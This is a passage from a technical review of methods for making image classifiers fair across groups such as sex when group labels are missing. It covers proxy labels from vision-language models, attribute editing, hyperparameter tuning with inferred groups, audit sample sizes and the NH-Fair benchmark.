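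These gains may partly reflect a classifier that predicts "attractive" more often. That raises the true positive rate of both groups, and the gap between them has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. Hwang and colleagues report neither accuracy nor false positive rates for this experiment, so the results do not rule this out. One reason to suspect it is that another term in their formula, as written, pulls together the features of pictures with and without the target label inside each cluster, which makes the two kinds of picture harder to tell apart.

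A second experiment is less open to this objection. It used an attribute network, trained on CelebA's sex labels, to predict race on UTKFace, with a training set in which race and sex were strongly correlated. The true positive rate rose from 67.2% to 74.4% for the worse-served sex and fell from 86.4% to 76.1% for the other. The gap shrank from 19.2 points to 1.7, but one sex lost more than the other gained.

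### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model is trained on images with text, so users can ask it about a picture in words. CLIP, a widely used one, scores how well a picture matches a caption. To get a proxy label for sex, a developer compares the scores for "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". This takes no labelled faces, and the developer can switch to another attribute by changing the captions. The wording of the captions affects the labels. For example, "a photo of a lady" suits an adult better than a girl, so it may produce more mistakes on children.

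These models usually recognise sex more easily than age group or race. Tan and colleagues found that large vision-language models still have accuracy gaps between subgroups, so their mistakes may not be random.

The scores can go directly into a loss designed for the fairness measure the developer cares about. Let sᵢ be the model's probability that person i is a woman, and fᵢ the smile detector's score for that person. The two groups' average scores are then approximately

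women: (s₁f₁ + … + sₙfₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ)

men: [(1 − s₁)f₁ + … + (1 − sₙ)fₙ] / [(1 − s₁) + … + (1 − sₙ)]

For demographic parity, the penalty is the squared difference between these averages over all pictures. For equal opportunity, it uses only the pictures of smiling people. For equalized odds, it adds a second squared difference for people who are not smiling.

Suppose four smiling people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being women, and detector scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The weighted average scores are 0.855 for women and 0.645 for men, a difference of 0.21. If the first two people are women and the others are men, the true difference is 0.30. Uncertain probabilities shrink the gap much as wrong labels do. A large network may also satisfy the last two penalties only on its training pictures, as it may with true group labels.

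Developers can also use the proxy labels to draw more training pictures from groups with a high loss. Weak labels may be good enough for this. If a vision-language model can detect few clues to a person's sex in a face, the smile detector probably can't detect many either, so it is less likely to treat that person unfairly because of sex. A wrong label for such a face does less harm than one for a man whose beard both models can detect. This reasoning fails when the detector does badly on a group for another reason, such as dark photographs, because the mislabelled people may then be the ones who most need help.

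*MAVias* (Sarridis, 2025) uses a vision-language model to represent all the visible features that are irrelevant to the target, rather than a single attribute. During training, a small extra layer turns these features into a score, which the method combines with the main network's score. The extra layer can account for whatever the irrelevant features predict, so training puts less pressure on the main network to learn them. Sarridis reports better results than earlier methods on CelebA and on the pictures of birds against land and water. The developer does not have to name the sensitive attribute, but the irrelevant features still have to be identified somehow.

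### Editing the attribute instead of predicting it

A generative model can change a face's apparent sex without labels for sex. In DiGA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the generator represents each face as a list of numbers, and shifting those numbers in a certain direction makes the face smile. To find that direction, they train a simple classifier to separate smiling from unsmiling faces. If most of the smiling people in the data are women, moving a face in that direction also makes it look more feminine.

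They use this side effect to isolate the correlated attribute:

1. Train two such classifiers with different penalties on large weights. The two directions then mix smiling and sex in different proportions.
2. Combine the directions so that the change in smiling cancels out. For example, if one changes smiling by 10 units and sex by 4, and the other changes them by 5 and 1, the first minus twice the second changes smiling by 0 and sex by 2.
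3. Make two new versions of each training picture by moving it in opposite directions along the combined direction, each time by a random amount.
4. Train a network to give the two versions similar features, and use this network for the final classifier.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one target and one correlated attribute, suitable proportions exist if one penalty is much larger than the other. In practice they try many combinations on a few pictures and use CLIP to check that the smile has not changed. A person could do this check instead. The edited pictures also show a developer which attribute is correlated with the target in the data.

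This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem that images and targets alone cannot identify a spurious feature, because the check adds information from CLIP or a person about what a smile looks like. If the check leaves out a feature that belongs to smiling, such as raised cheeks, the method could wrongly train the network to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on CelebA, DiGA produces a smaller equalized odds gap and better accuracy in the worst subgroup than ordinary training, without a loss of overall accuracy. DiGA never assigns anyone to a group, so it gives developers no proxy labels for measuring the gap.

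### Does a classifier that ignores such edits treat groups equally?

A classifier is counterfactually fair with respect to sex if it gives the same answer after an edit changes someone's apparent sex. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this property also closes the gap between groups.

The researchers first used InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, to change the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA pictures and 632 LFW pictures. Five people compared each edited picture with the original on features such as facial hair, the jawline and the Adam's apple, and checked that the rest of the face had stayed the same. Only 230 CelebA pairs and 144 LFW pairs received at least three votes in favour. Five other people then checked these pairs and judged that the edit had changed sex correctly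 in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs.

The researchers trained hair-colour classifiers and measured how often each one's answer changed after an edit. They also measured the equalized odds gap on CelebA's ordinary test set, using the larger of the gap's two parts.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers changed by the edit | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
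| Edited pictures added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 points |
| Penalty for changed answers | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 52.3 points |
| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 points |

SenSeI and LASSI are two other methods for making a classifier less sensitive to small changes in an attribute. SenSeI's penalty removed three quarters of the changed answers, but the gap grew by 3.9 points. That increase is too small to count as real harm, since it corresponds to about seven of the 180 blond men. LASSI narrowed the gap by 15 points but lowered accuracy, and its answers changed almost as often as the ordinary classifier's.

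The smile detectors trained on LFW were much fairer between groups but more sensitive to edits. With ordinary training, 18.1% of answers changed and the equalized odds gap was 7.7 points. The penalty about halved the share of changed answers, to 9.2%, while the gap was 8.7 points. The two tests therefore measure different things, and one cannot replace the other.

Jung, Yu and colleagues use features like hair length to explain the difference. Hair length is correlated with sex but isn't caused by features such as a beard or jawline, so an edit that changes only sex leaves hair length unchanged. A classifier that associates long hair with being blond can make the same prediction before and after the edit and still do badly on blond men, most of whom have short hair.

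They also prove an upper limit on the gap for a classifier that no such edit affects. Changing only a blond person's hair length, while keeping the hair colour as it appears in the picture, can change the probability of the answer "blond" by some maximum amount. The gap between blond men and blond women can't exceed the average of this maximum over all blond people, so it must be zero if the classifier ignores hair length. The proof assumes that hair length is the only other feature linked to sex, whereas a real photograph has many.

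Earlier work on tabular data found that counterfactual fairness could also lead to group fairness. Jung, Yu and colleagues argue that images are different because sex recorded in a table usually refers to something fixed at birth, while sex visible in a photograph is a set of features that correlate with hairstyle and accessories.

DiGA may partly avoid this problem, because it takes its direction from whatever is linked to the target in the data. If long hair goes with blond hair in the training pictures, the edits can change hair length as well as the face. Jung, Yu and colleagues instead train a new classifier to resist the edits while also learning from an ordinary classifier, because they found that ordinary classifiers rely less on features like hair length than classifiers trained to ignore the edits. They report that this achieves both kinds of fairness on their two datasets.

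## How can a method be tuned and checked without group labels?

Most methods that find or predict the missing groups have settings to choose. For example, the settings in Just Train Twice (JTT) include how many passes to train the first network for and the weight λ to give the examples it gets wrong. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, but they can calculate that accuracy only if the set has group labels.

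Liu and colleagues, who developed JTT, measured how much this matters by tuning three methods on CelebA's hair-colour task twice, once for worst-subgroup accuracy and once for average accuracy. The table gives the resulting test accuracy in the worst subgroup.

| Method | Settings chosen by worst-subgroup accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% |
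| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Researchers still choose settings using group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy, computed from group labels, to pick the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without such labels.

### Why average accuracy selects the biased model

Suppose a developer has two hair-colour models and must choose between them on CelebA's validation set. The accuracies here are invented.

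| Subgroup | Validation pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 8,535 | 95% | 93% |
| Dark-haired men | 8,276 | 99% | 96% |
| Blond women | 2,874 | 85% | 90% |
| Blond men | 182 | 45% | 85% |
| Everyone | 19,867 | 94.8% | 93.7% |

Model A has higher average accuracy, although model B classifies 73 more blond men correctly. Classifying every blond man correctly would raise model A's average by only half a percentage point. A model that does better on blond men will therefore still have lower average accuracy than model A if its additional errors on other images lower the average by more than half a point.

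Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, explain how the same problem arises during training:

1. The network learns the shortcut first. Average accuracy on the validation set rises quickly, because the shortcut usually works there too.
2. To get the exceptions right, the network has to rely less on the shortcut. For a while, its accuracy on the exceptions rises but its accuracy on the majority falls, and the average dips.
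3. A developer who stops training when average accuracy stops improving keeps a model from before the dip.
4. The developer then compares settings by the same average, which favours those that behave most like ordinary training. JTT with λ = 1 is ordinary training.

They observed the dip in a network trained on the bird pictures described earlier. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour weaker penalties on large weights and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions.

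### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio they call the price of unawareness:

price = (best worst-group accuracy with any setting) / (worst-group accuracy with the setting that has the highest average validation accuracy)

Both accuracies come from the test set. A price of 1 means that the developer lost nothing by not having group labels. On CelebA, they used 15% of the training pictures and a fairly small network:

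| Method | Worst-subgroup accuracy, setting chosen by average accuracy | Mean over all settings tried | Price of unawareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.01 |
| MaskTune | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |
| Just Train Twice | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| Learning from Failure | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |

MaskTune hides the parts of each picture that an ordinary model relies on most, then trains the model further. For Learning from Failure, one setting reached about 67%, which is 1.68 times the 40% reached by the chosen setting. For both Learning from Failure and JTT, picking a setting at random would have worked better on average than picking the one with the highest validation accuracy.

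A method with a low ratio can still perform poorly. Ordinary training has a ratio close to 1 because none of its settings does well. The ratio also overstates how much group labels would help in practice, because its numerator is the best result that any setting achieves on the test set, and a developer tuning on a labelled validation set might not find that setting.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects CelebA results for models chosen without validation group labels. CVaR, Learning from Failure and JTT all have lower worst-subgroup accuracy than ordinary training, which reaches 47.7%. The worst-subgroup figures for these three methods match those Liu and colleagues report for tuning by average accuracy. However, the overall accuracies beside them match the models that Liu and colleagues tuned with group labels, so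 the two columns appear to describe different models.

The comparison with ordinary training is also uncertain. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose every model by the same rule, JTT and Learning from Failure scored 3 to 5 points higher than ordinary training. Both sets of results support the conclusion that these methods lose most of their advantage without validation labels, but not the conclusion that they do worse than ordinary training. MaskTune's results vary even more, from 37.0% in the table above to 78.0% in Arefin and colleagues' table.

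### A method with no settings of its own

If choosing settings brings the bias back, one solution is to have none to choose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB) for this purpose:

1. Train an ordinary network and record the loss on every training picture after each pass.
2. For each target value, sort the pictures into two clusters by their whole loss history.
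3. Copy randomly chosen pictures from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.

JTT uses the first network's mistakes at a single point in training, and the best point differs between datasets. Recording each image's loss throughout training avoids having to choose one. An image that the network learned on the second pass and one that it memorised on the fortieth may both end with a loss near zero, but their loss histories are very different.

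On CelebA, TAB raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 34.8% to 40.0%, which means it classified about nine more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly. Overall accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.7%. Group DRO, which used group labels, reached 85.7% on the worst subgroup. Much of the difference is due to TAB's clusters, because the smaller ones contained only 41% of the blond men, and blond men still made up only 9.4% of the enlarged dataset. TAB did better on the bird pictures, where worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 44.9% to 55.9%.

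TAB took up to 2.5 times as long as one ordinary training run, but it needs no search over settings. On a dataset of coloured digits, trying all of JTT's settings took almost 15 times as long as running TAB. However, TAB uses the ordinary classifier's learning rate and penalty on large weights, which the researchers chose by average accuracy.

### Stand-in groups for the validation set

Other methods keep the search but replace the true groups in the validation set with inferred ones. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) presents Antigone, which treats the validation pictures that an ordinary classifier gets wrong as the disadvantaged group and the rest as the advantaged group.

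As with other proxy labels, random errors shrink the measured gap by a constant factor, here 1 − α − β. α is the share of truly disadvantaged people among those the classifier got right, and β is the share of truly advantaged people among those it got wrong. For equal opportunity, both shares are computed only over people with the positive target. In one of the paper's examples, men were the disadvantaged group and made up 4% of the blond people the classifier got right and 65% of those it got wrong. That makes α 0.04 and β 0.35, so a true gap of 30 points would be measured as about 18. The developer can still rank settings by their measured gaps, because a constant factor doesn't change the order.

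To choose the ordinary classifier, Antigone averages the pictures in each of the two sets, pixel by pixel, and picks the classifier whose average pictures differ most. Mixing the groups shrinks this difference by the same factor, 1 − α − β, so the largest difference should indicate the least mixed groups.

The proxy labels are not random, however. The ordinary classifier scores 100% on one of Antigone's groups and 0% on the other, whatever its true gap between men and women. Antigone can help rank settings, but a gap measured on its groups cannot replace an audit. Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes depend on the image. In a test with simulated random errors, JTT reached 73.9% in the worst subgroup, compared with 66.7% using Antigone's labels.

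Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) introduce EVaLS in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. EVaLS retrains only a model's last layer, on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss pictures. To tune it without group labels, they use EIIL, the method that splits pictures into environments by an ordinary model's predictions. For hair colour, EIIL divides a separate part of the validation set into two environments for each target value. They then choose the settings with the best accuracy in the worst of these four environments.

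Cross-risk minimisation (XRM) infers groups for the training and validation sets together. In *Discovering environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) train two networks, each on a random half of the training pictures. When one network confidently misclassifies a picture from the other half, XRM may replace that picture's label with the wrong answer, and the other network then learns from the changed label. With two possible answers, the probability of a change is 2p − 1, where p is the network's confidence, so a wrong answer with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time. These changes push both networks to rely more on the shortcut. XRM keeps the pair of networks with the most changed labels, then puts every picture that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in another.

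Arefin and colleagues' method, CoBalT, infers groups from visual concepts rather than from a classifier's mistakes. It divides images into regions, sorts the regions into recurring concepts, and treats each combination of a concept and a target value as a group. They compared three rules for deciding when to stop training. Worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA was 88.0% when the rule used true group labels, 89.2% when it used inferred groups, and 81.1% when it used average accuracy. Nothing else changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the stopping rule.

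Unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA) starts with self-supervised learning, which trains a network on pictures without any target labels, for instance by teaching it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, freeze this network and train a simple classifier on its features to predict the target. A classifier this simple can't easily memorise the exceptions, so its answer b mostly reflects the shortcut. They then train the final network with

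P(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x)_y + η · log P(y | b))

where h(x)_y is the network's own score for answer y and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that 98% of the people whom the simple classifier calls "not blond" really aren't blond. With η = 1, the adjustment lowers "blond" by log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, relative to "not blond". To fit a blond man in this set, the network's own score for "blond" has to make up that difference. The developers drop the adjustment after training and use h alone.

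The simple classifier also supplies the validation groups, the combinations of true target and b. For hair colour, uLA chooses the model with the highest accuracy in the worst of the four combinations. On a set of artificially corrupted photographs, a similar score that averages over the combinations correlated at 0.82 with the true group-balanced test accuracy, compared with 0.69 when the first network had learned from target labels. A network trained with target labels may fit its training set completely, which makes the score nearly the same as average accuracy.

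These are the worst-subgroup results on CelebA's hair-colour task:

| Method | Inferred validation groups | True group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT with Antigone | 68.1% | 78.6% |
| Automatic feature reweighting with Antigone | 81% | 82% |
| EVaLS | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| uLA | 86.5% | – |
| Group DRO with XRM | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| CoBalT | 89.2% | 88.0% |

The last column uses true labels only for validation, except for Group DRO, which also uses them in training. Most differences between the columns amount to one or two images of blond men, so inferred groups were about as good as real ones for every method except JTT. Even for JTT, Antigone worked well for reducing the demographic parity gap. At about 91% overall accuracy, that gap was 8.3 points with Antigone and 8.4 with true labels. The equal opportunity gap, however, was 13.1 points with Antigone and 6.8 with true labels.

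CelebA's hair-colour task suits these methods because sex is easy to learn and strongly linked to hair colour. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on coloured digits like those Lin and colleagues used to show that the shortcut can't be identified from training data. XRM raised accuracy from 37% to 71% when shape was the valid cue, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was, because it treats whatever the network learns fastest as a shortcut.

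Inferred groups, like the clusters described earlier, lose their value when the sensitive attribute doesn't help predict the target. On image datasets with a strong shortcut, the share of minority examples in EIIL's two environments differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points. On two text datasets without one, Ghaznavi and colleagues found differences of only 1 to 2 points in the classes they report. The difference would probably also be small for a smile detector that is slightly worse for heavier people, if weight and smiling aren't strongly linked.

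Inferred groups can work better than incomplete labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two shortcuts and supplied labels for only one. EVaLS did better on the worst combination of the two shortcuts when they chose its settings with inferred environments than with the available labels. A developer who tunes a classifier with sex labels alone could likewise miss a bias by age.

### Tuning with a few group labels

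Labelling a small part of the validation set may be enough. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on 993 of CelebA's validation pictures and reached 82.2% accuracy on the worst subgroup, about the same as with the full set. A random sample of that size contains about nine blond men. Nine pictures can help distinguish a setting with 40% accuracy from one with 80%, but they are too few to distinguish 80% from 85%.

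Group labels can mislead when there are even fewer pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that, with two minority pictures in the validation set, a long search may find a model that classifies both correctly by chance. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) finds that choosing settings by worst-group loss works well with plenty of data, but in its small-sample experiments this sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss.

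### Checking a classifier with two separate datasets

An auditor may have the classifier's predictions in one dataset and people's groups in another. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that records its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. Occupation links the two datasets. The method finds every joint distribution of the three variables that fits both datasets and calculates the fairness gap for each. The true gap lies between the smallest and largest results.

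The invented smile detector from the first section flags 470 of 1,000 people. Suppose two photo agencies supplied 500 pictures each, and 300 of the flagged people come from agency A and 170 from agency B. The auditor has no sex labels but knows from the agencies' records that 90% of A's pictures and 10% of B's show women.

- In A, only 50 people are men, so between 250 and 300 of the flagged people are women.
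- In B, only 50 people are women, so between 0 and 50 of the flagged people are women.
- In total, the detector flags 250 to 350 of the 500 women and 120 to 220 of the 500 men.

The demographic parity gap is therefore between 6 and 46 points, and the true value is 28. Without knowing anyone's sex, the auditor has shown that the detector flags women more often. But if women made up half of each agency's pictures, the same calculation would allow any gap from 74 points in the men's favour to 74 in the women's.

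Ramineni and colleagues tested their method in 25,000 simulations with three yes-or-no variables. The bounds always contained the true demographic parity gap, but they were 57 points apart on average. The middle of the possible values was nearly right on average, but its error had a standard deviation of 15 points. Bounds this wide can sometimes reveal a large gap but will rarely show whether a five-point gap exists. The experiments used simulated and tabular data. Photographs often lack a recorded variable that links them to a census.

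### How many labelled pictures reveal a five-point gap?

For a small gap, the auditor needs group labels on a sample of test pictures. Let p₁ and p₂ be the classifier's accuracy for two groups. A standard formula gives the number of pictures needed from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For accuracies of 90% and 85%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. The number of pictures to label depends on how common the groups are:

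| Comparison | Rates | Pictures to label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two equal groups | 90% and 85% | about 1,400 |
| Accuracy, two equal groups | 75% and 70% | about 2,500 |
| True positive rate, two equal groups, half the people smiling | 90% and 85% | about 2,700 |
| Accuracy, a group of 5.8% against everyone else | 85% and 90% | about 7,200 |
| Accuracy, a subgroup of 0.9% against everyone else | 85% and 90% | about 45,000 |

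The last two rows match the shares of faces labelled "Chubby" and of blond men in CelebA's training set, and apply if the auditor labels randomly chosen pictures. The 45,000 pictures would include about 400 blond men, more than twice as many as in CelebA's test set.

Large gaps can be found with far fewer labelled pictures. The invented detector finds 95% of women's smiles and 75% of men's, and about 46 smiling people of each sex would usually be enough to detect that gap. However, a small sample can't show that a classifier is fair. With 200 pictures from each group and accuracies near 90% and 85%, the margin of error on the gap is 6.5 points, so the true gap could be five points even if the measured gap is zero.

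Auditors can reduce the work by choosing which pictures to label. For equal opportunity, they need group labels only for people who are smiling, which halves the 2,700 in the table. For a rare group, they can use an attribute classifier to find likely members and label more of those pictures. They must also label a random sample of the rest and weight each picture by the inverse of its probability of being selected. Otherwise the audit would leave out members the attribute classifier fails to recognise, and the classifier under test may do worst on the same people.

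## Do the special methods beat a well-tuned ordinary classifier?

In their NH-Fair benchmark, Tan and colleagues tuned ordinary training as carefully as 13 alternatives, and most of the alternatives did not reliably beat it. They built the benchmark because many papers neglect this baseline. A new fairness method looks better than it is when its developers compare it with a badly tuned ordinary classifier.

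### The contest and its rule

The benchmark uses seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Women and men |
| UTKFace | Sex | White and non-white people |
| FairFace | Which of seven ethnic groups | Women and men |
| FACET | Whether the face is visible | Women and men |
| HAM10000 | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | People under and over 60 |
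| Fitzpatrick17k | Whether a skin condition is malignant | Lighter and darker skin |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Land and water backgrounds |

Tan and colleagues allowed each method 100 to 200 trials of different settings on each dataset. These settings included the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the method's own settings and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into changes to the network. The main results are averages over five runs, and the whole project took about 1.1 years of computing on one graphics processor.

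They judge a method by whether it achieves "fairness without harm". For every group a, it must satisfy

error of the new classifier in group a ≤ error of the ordinary classifier in group a

The ordinary classifier in this rule should be a strong one. Tan and colleagues find the best accuracy that any ordinary model reached for each group, then choose the model that comes closest to both. Suppose one model classifies 93% of women and 87% of men correctly, and another classifies 91% of women and 90% of men correctly. The best accuracies are 93% for women and 90% for men. The first model is 3 points away and the second is 2 points away, so the second becomes the baseline.

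A fairness method that reached 92% accuracy for both sexes would then pass. One that reached 90.5% for both would also have no gap, but it would fail because accuracy for women would fall by half a percentage point. If several versions of a method pass on the validation set, Tan and colleagues choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If none passes, they prefer a version that helps the worse-off group but harms the other to one that harms both.

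### Wavy hair on CelebA

Tan and colleagues report overall accuracy, the accuracy of the worse-off sex and the gap. Together these imply the separate figures for women and men:

| Method | Women | Men | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Random augmentation | 83.9% | 90.7% | 6.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Fairness penalty | 83.2% | 89.1% | 5.9 points | 6.1 points |
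| Group DRO | 83.5% | 89.8% | 6.3 points | 21.3 points |

The fairness penalty narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes by raising the error rate for both, so it fails the no-harm rule. But it also cut the equalized odds gap by two thirds, and a developer who cares most about equal error rates might accept about one more mistake per hundred people in return. A harsher penalty, MCDP, shrank the demographic parity gap from 32.8 points to 6.9 but lowered overall accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3%.

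Group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group, made almost no difference to accuracy. Women's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, little more than the usual variation between runs.

### The method that never harmed a group

Random augmentation alters the training pictures, for example by rotating or shifting them, so that the network sees more varied examples. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes because these could alter a person's apparent skin tone. Random augmentation was not designed for fairness and doesn't use group labels, but it was the only method to meet the no-harm rule on all seven test sets. FSCL, which teaches the network to represent people with the same target similarly whichever group they belong to, was next best with four. Group DRO met the rule on one test set, and the fairness penalty met it on none.

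Last-layer retraining (DFR) met the rule on all seven validation sets but only two test sets. DFR normally trains the new layer on validation data, which may explain why it did better there.

The gains from random augmentation were small. Accuracy or AUC for the worse-off group rose by 0.1 points on CelebA and by 1.8 points on Fitzpatrick17k, the largest gain, and didn't change on HAM10000. Tan and colleagues write that the method consistently brings parity gains, but in their own results the gap in accuracy or AUC widened slightly on five of the seven datasets, because the better-off group gained more. Random augmentation is an easy way to improve a classifier for most people, but a developer who needs to close a gap will have to do something else as well.

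Combining it with other methods gave mixed results. Adding it to Group DRO raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 91.4% to 92.2% on UTKFace but left that accuracy unchanged on HAM10000.

### How much the optimiser matters

Changing the optimiser can affect fairness as much as adding a fairness method. On CelebA, ordinary training gave an accuracy gap of 6.8 points with the SGD optimiser and 7.9 with Adam. That difference is more than twice the improvement from Group DRO. Across four optimisers, the equalized odds gap ranged from 18.1 to 20.7 points. A team that trained its baseline with a poor optimiser and its own method with a good one could therefore report an improvement even if the method had no effect.

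No optimiser was best in every case. Tan and colleagues compared the optimiser's influence with that of batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update) and network size. The optimiser mattered most in 23 of 35 comparisons. They suggest tuning it first and starting from a network already trained to recognise objects.

*SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) reports improvements of up to 2.7 points in equalized odds and 3.5% in accuracy on CelebA and UTKFace. The method uses group labels to pick difficult examples, such as people with the same target but a different sensitive attribute, and trains the network to represent them similarly. The fairness gain may be real, but it is about as large as the range across optimisers in NH-Fair. The two papers' experiments differ, so this comparison only indicates how carefully the baseline needs tuning.

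### Why birds are easier than faces

Several methods that achieve little on faces do very well on Waterbirds, the bird pictures described earlier:

| Method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA equalized odds gap | Waterbirds accuracy | Waterbirds equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 18.1 points | 85.6% | 33.5 points |
| Balanced sampling | 86.4% | 18.2 points | 87.4% | 9.1 points |
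| DFR | 86.6% | 18.2 points | 89.8% | 2.2 points |
| OxonFair | 86.5% | 21.9 points | 90.3% | 5.0 points |

OxonFair adjusts a classifier's decisions after training. On Waterbirds, it improved accuracy by almost five points and nearly eliminated the equalized odds gap, but it did neither on CelebA.

Tan and colleagues suspect that a correlation between birds and backgrounds is easier to remove than the subtler differences between groups of people. The test sets probably contribute too. The Waterbirds test pictures lack the training set's link between birds and backgrounds, so a classifier that ignores the background scores higher. Tan and colleagues split CelebA at random, which leaves the same link between sex and wavy hair in the training and test sets, so a classifier that ignores sex loses information that would help it predict wavy hair in the test pictures.

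Outside Waterbirds, the largest gain for a worse-off group came from LAFTR, which trains the network to keep a second network from predicting group membership. On FACET, it raised that group's accuracy from 64.3% to 68.6%. But the standard deviation over five runs was 8.6 points, so a developer who trained it once could easily get a worse result than with ordinary training.

### What this implies for developers without group labels

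NH-Fair does not test methods such as Just Train Twice or adversarially reweighted learning. All the alternatives it tests, except random augmentation, use group labels in some way. The results are still discouraging for label-free methods, because most of them try to recover the information that labels provide. If Group DRO does not improve a wavy-hair classifier even with sex labels, a method that has to infer sex is unlikely to do better.

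The closest test is of FIS, which needs group labels only for the validation set. It selects training pictures that are predicted to help both accuracy and fairness. FIS failed the no-harm rule on all seven test sets, and women's accuracy on CelebA was 4.4 points lower than with ordinary training. This may be partly because Tan and colleagues had to adapt FIS from another setting, and their version trains on only some of the available pictures.

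Choosing settings by average performance did a lot of harm in the hair-colour experiments but less in NH-Fair. There, choosing the ordinary model this way lowered performance for the worse-off group by at most 1.1 points, because the groups are large enough to affect the average. On all seven datasets, random augmentation chosen the same way still did better for the worse-off group than ordinary training, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. A developer with no group labels could have obtained that benefit.

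### Are large vision-language models fairer?

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the same tasks without training them further. None matched the ordinary classifier on wavy hair. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Overall | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 86.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |
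| Llama 4 Scout (109) | 83.7% | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| CLIP (0.15) | 74.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 74.0% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72) | 68.8% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34) | 44.8% | 53.4% | 32.7% |

Gemma and Qwen had smaller gaps than the ordinary classifier but were less accurate for both sexes. LLaVA's equalized odds gap was 2.6 points, smaller than any trained classifier's, but LLaVA was wrong more often than right. It probably labelled most people "wavy", which gives both sexes similar error rates. Two methods for removing bias from CLIP narrowed its accuracy gap from 16.0 points to 15.6 and 13.7, but both slightly lowered accuracy for women.

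On UTKFace, CLIP and the four large models recognised sex correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the ordinary classifier. This supports using them to produce proxy labels for sex. But their accuracy for FairFace's seven ethnic groups was only 57% to 67%.

Larger models were more accurate on average, but usually no fairer. These figures average five datasets, leaving out the two medical ones:

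| Family | Sizes compared | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 and 34 billion | 68.2% → 70.8% | 3.9 → 7.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 billion | 77.4% → 78.4% | 2.9 → 3.4 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | 67.3% → 75.8% | 10.5 → 3.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 and 90 billion | 74.5% → 76.0% | 10.1 → 11.1 points |

The gap narrowed only for Gemma, whose 12-billion-parameter model had a still smaller gap of 2.1 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a different model family improves fairness more than choosing a larger model. They can't say why the families differ, because companies publish little about how they train their models.

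The wording of the question usually made little difference. But asking the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify hair texture, instead of asking whether the person had wavy hair, raised its accuracy on CelebA from 66.2% to 74.8% and widened the gap between the sexes from 1.8 points to 23.6. Developers should therefore test the exact question the finished system will use.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The companies may also have trained the models on some of the test pictures, which would make the scores too high.

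### When only eight pictures show the rare subgroup

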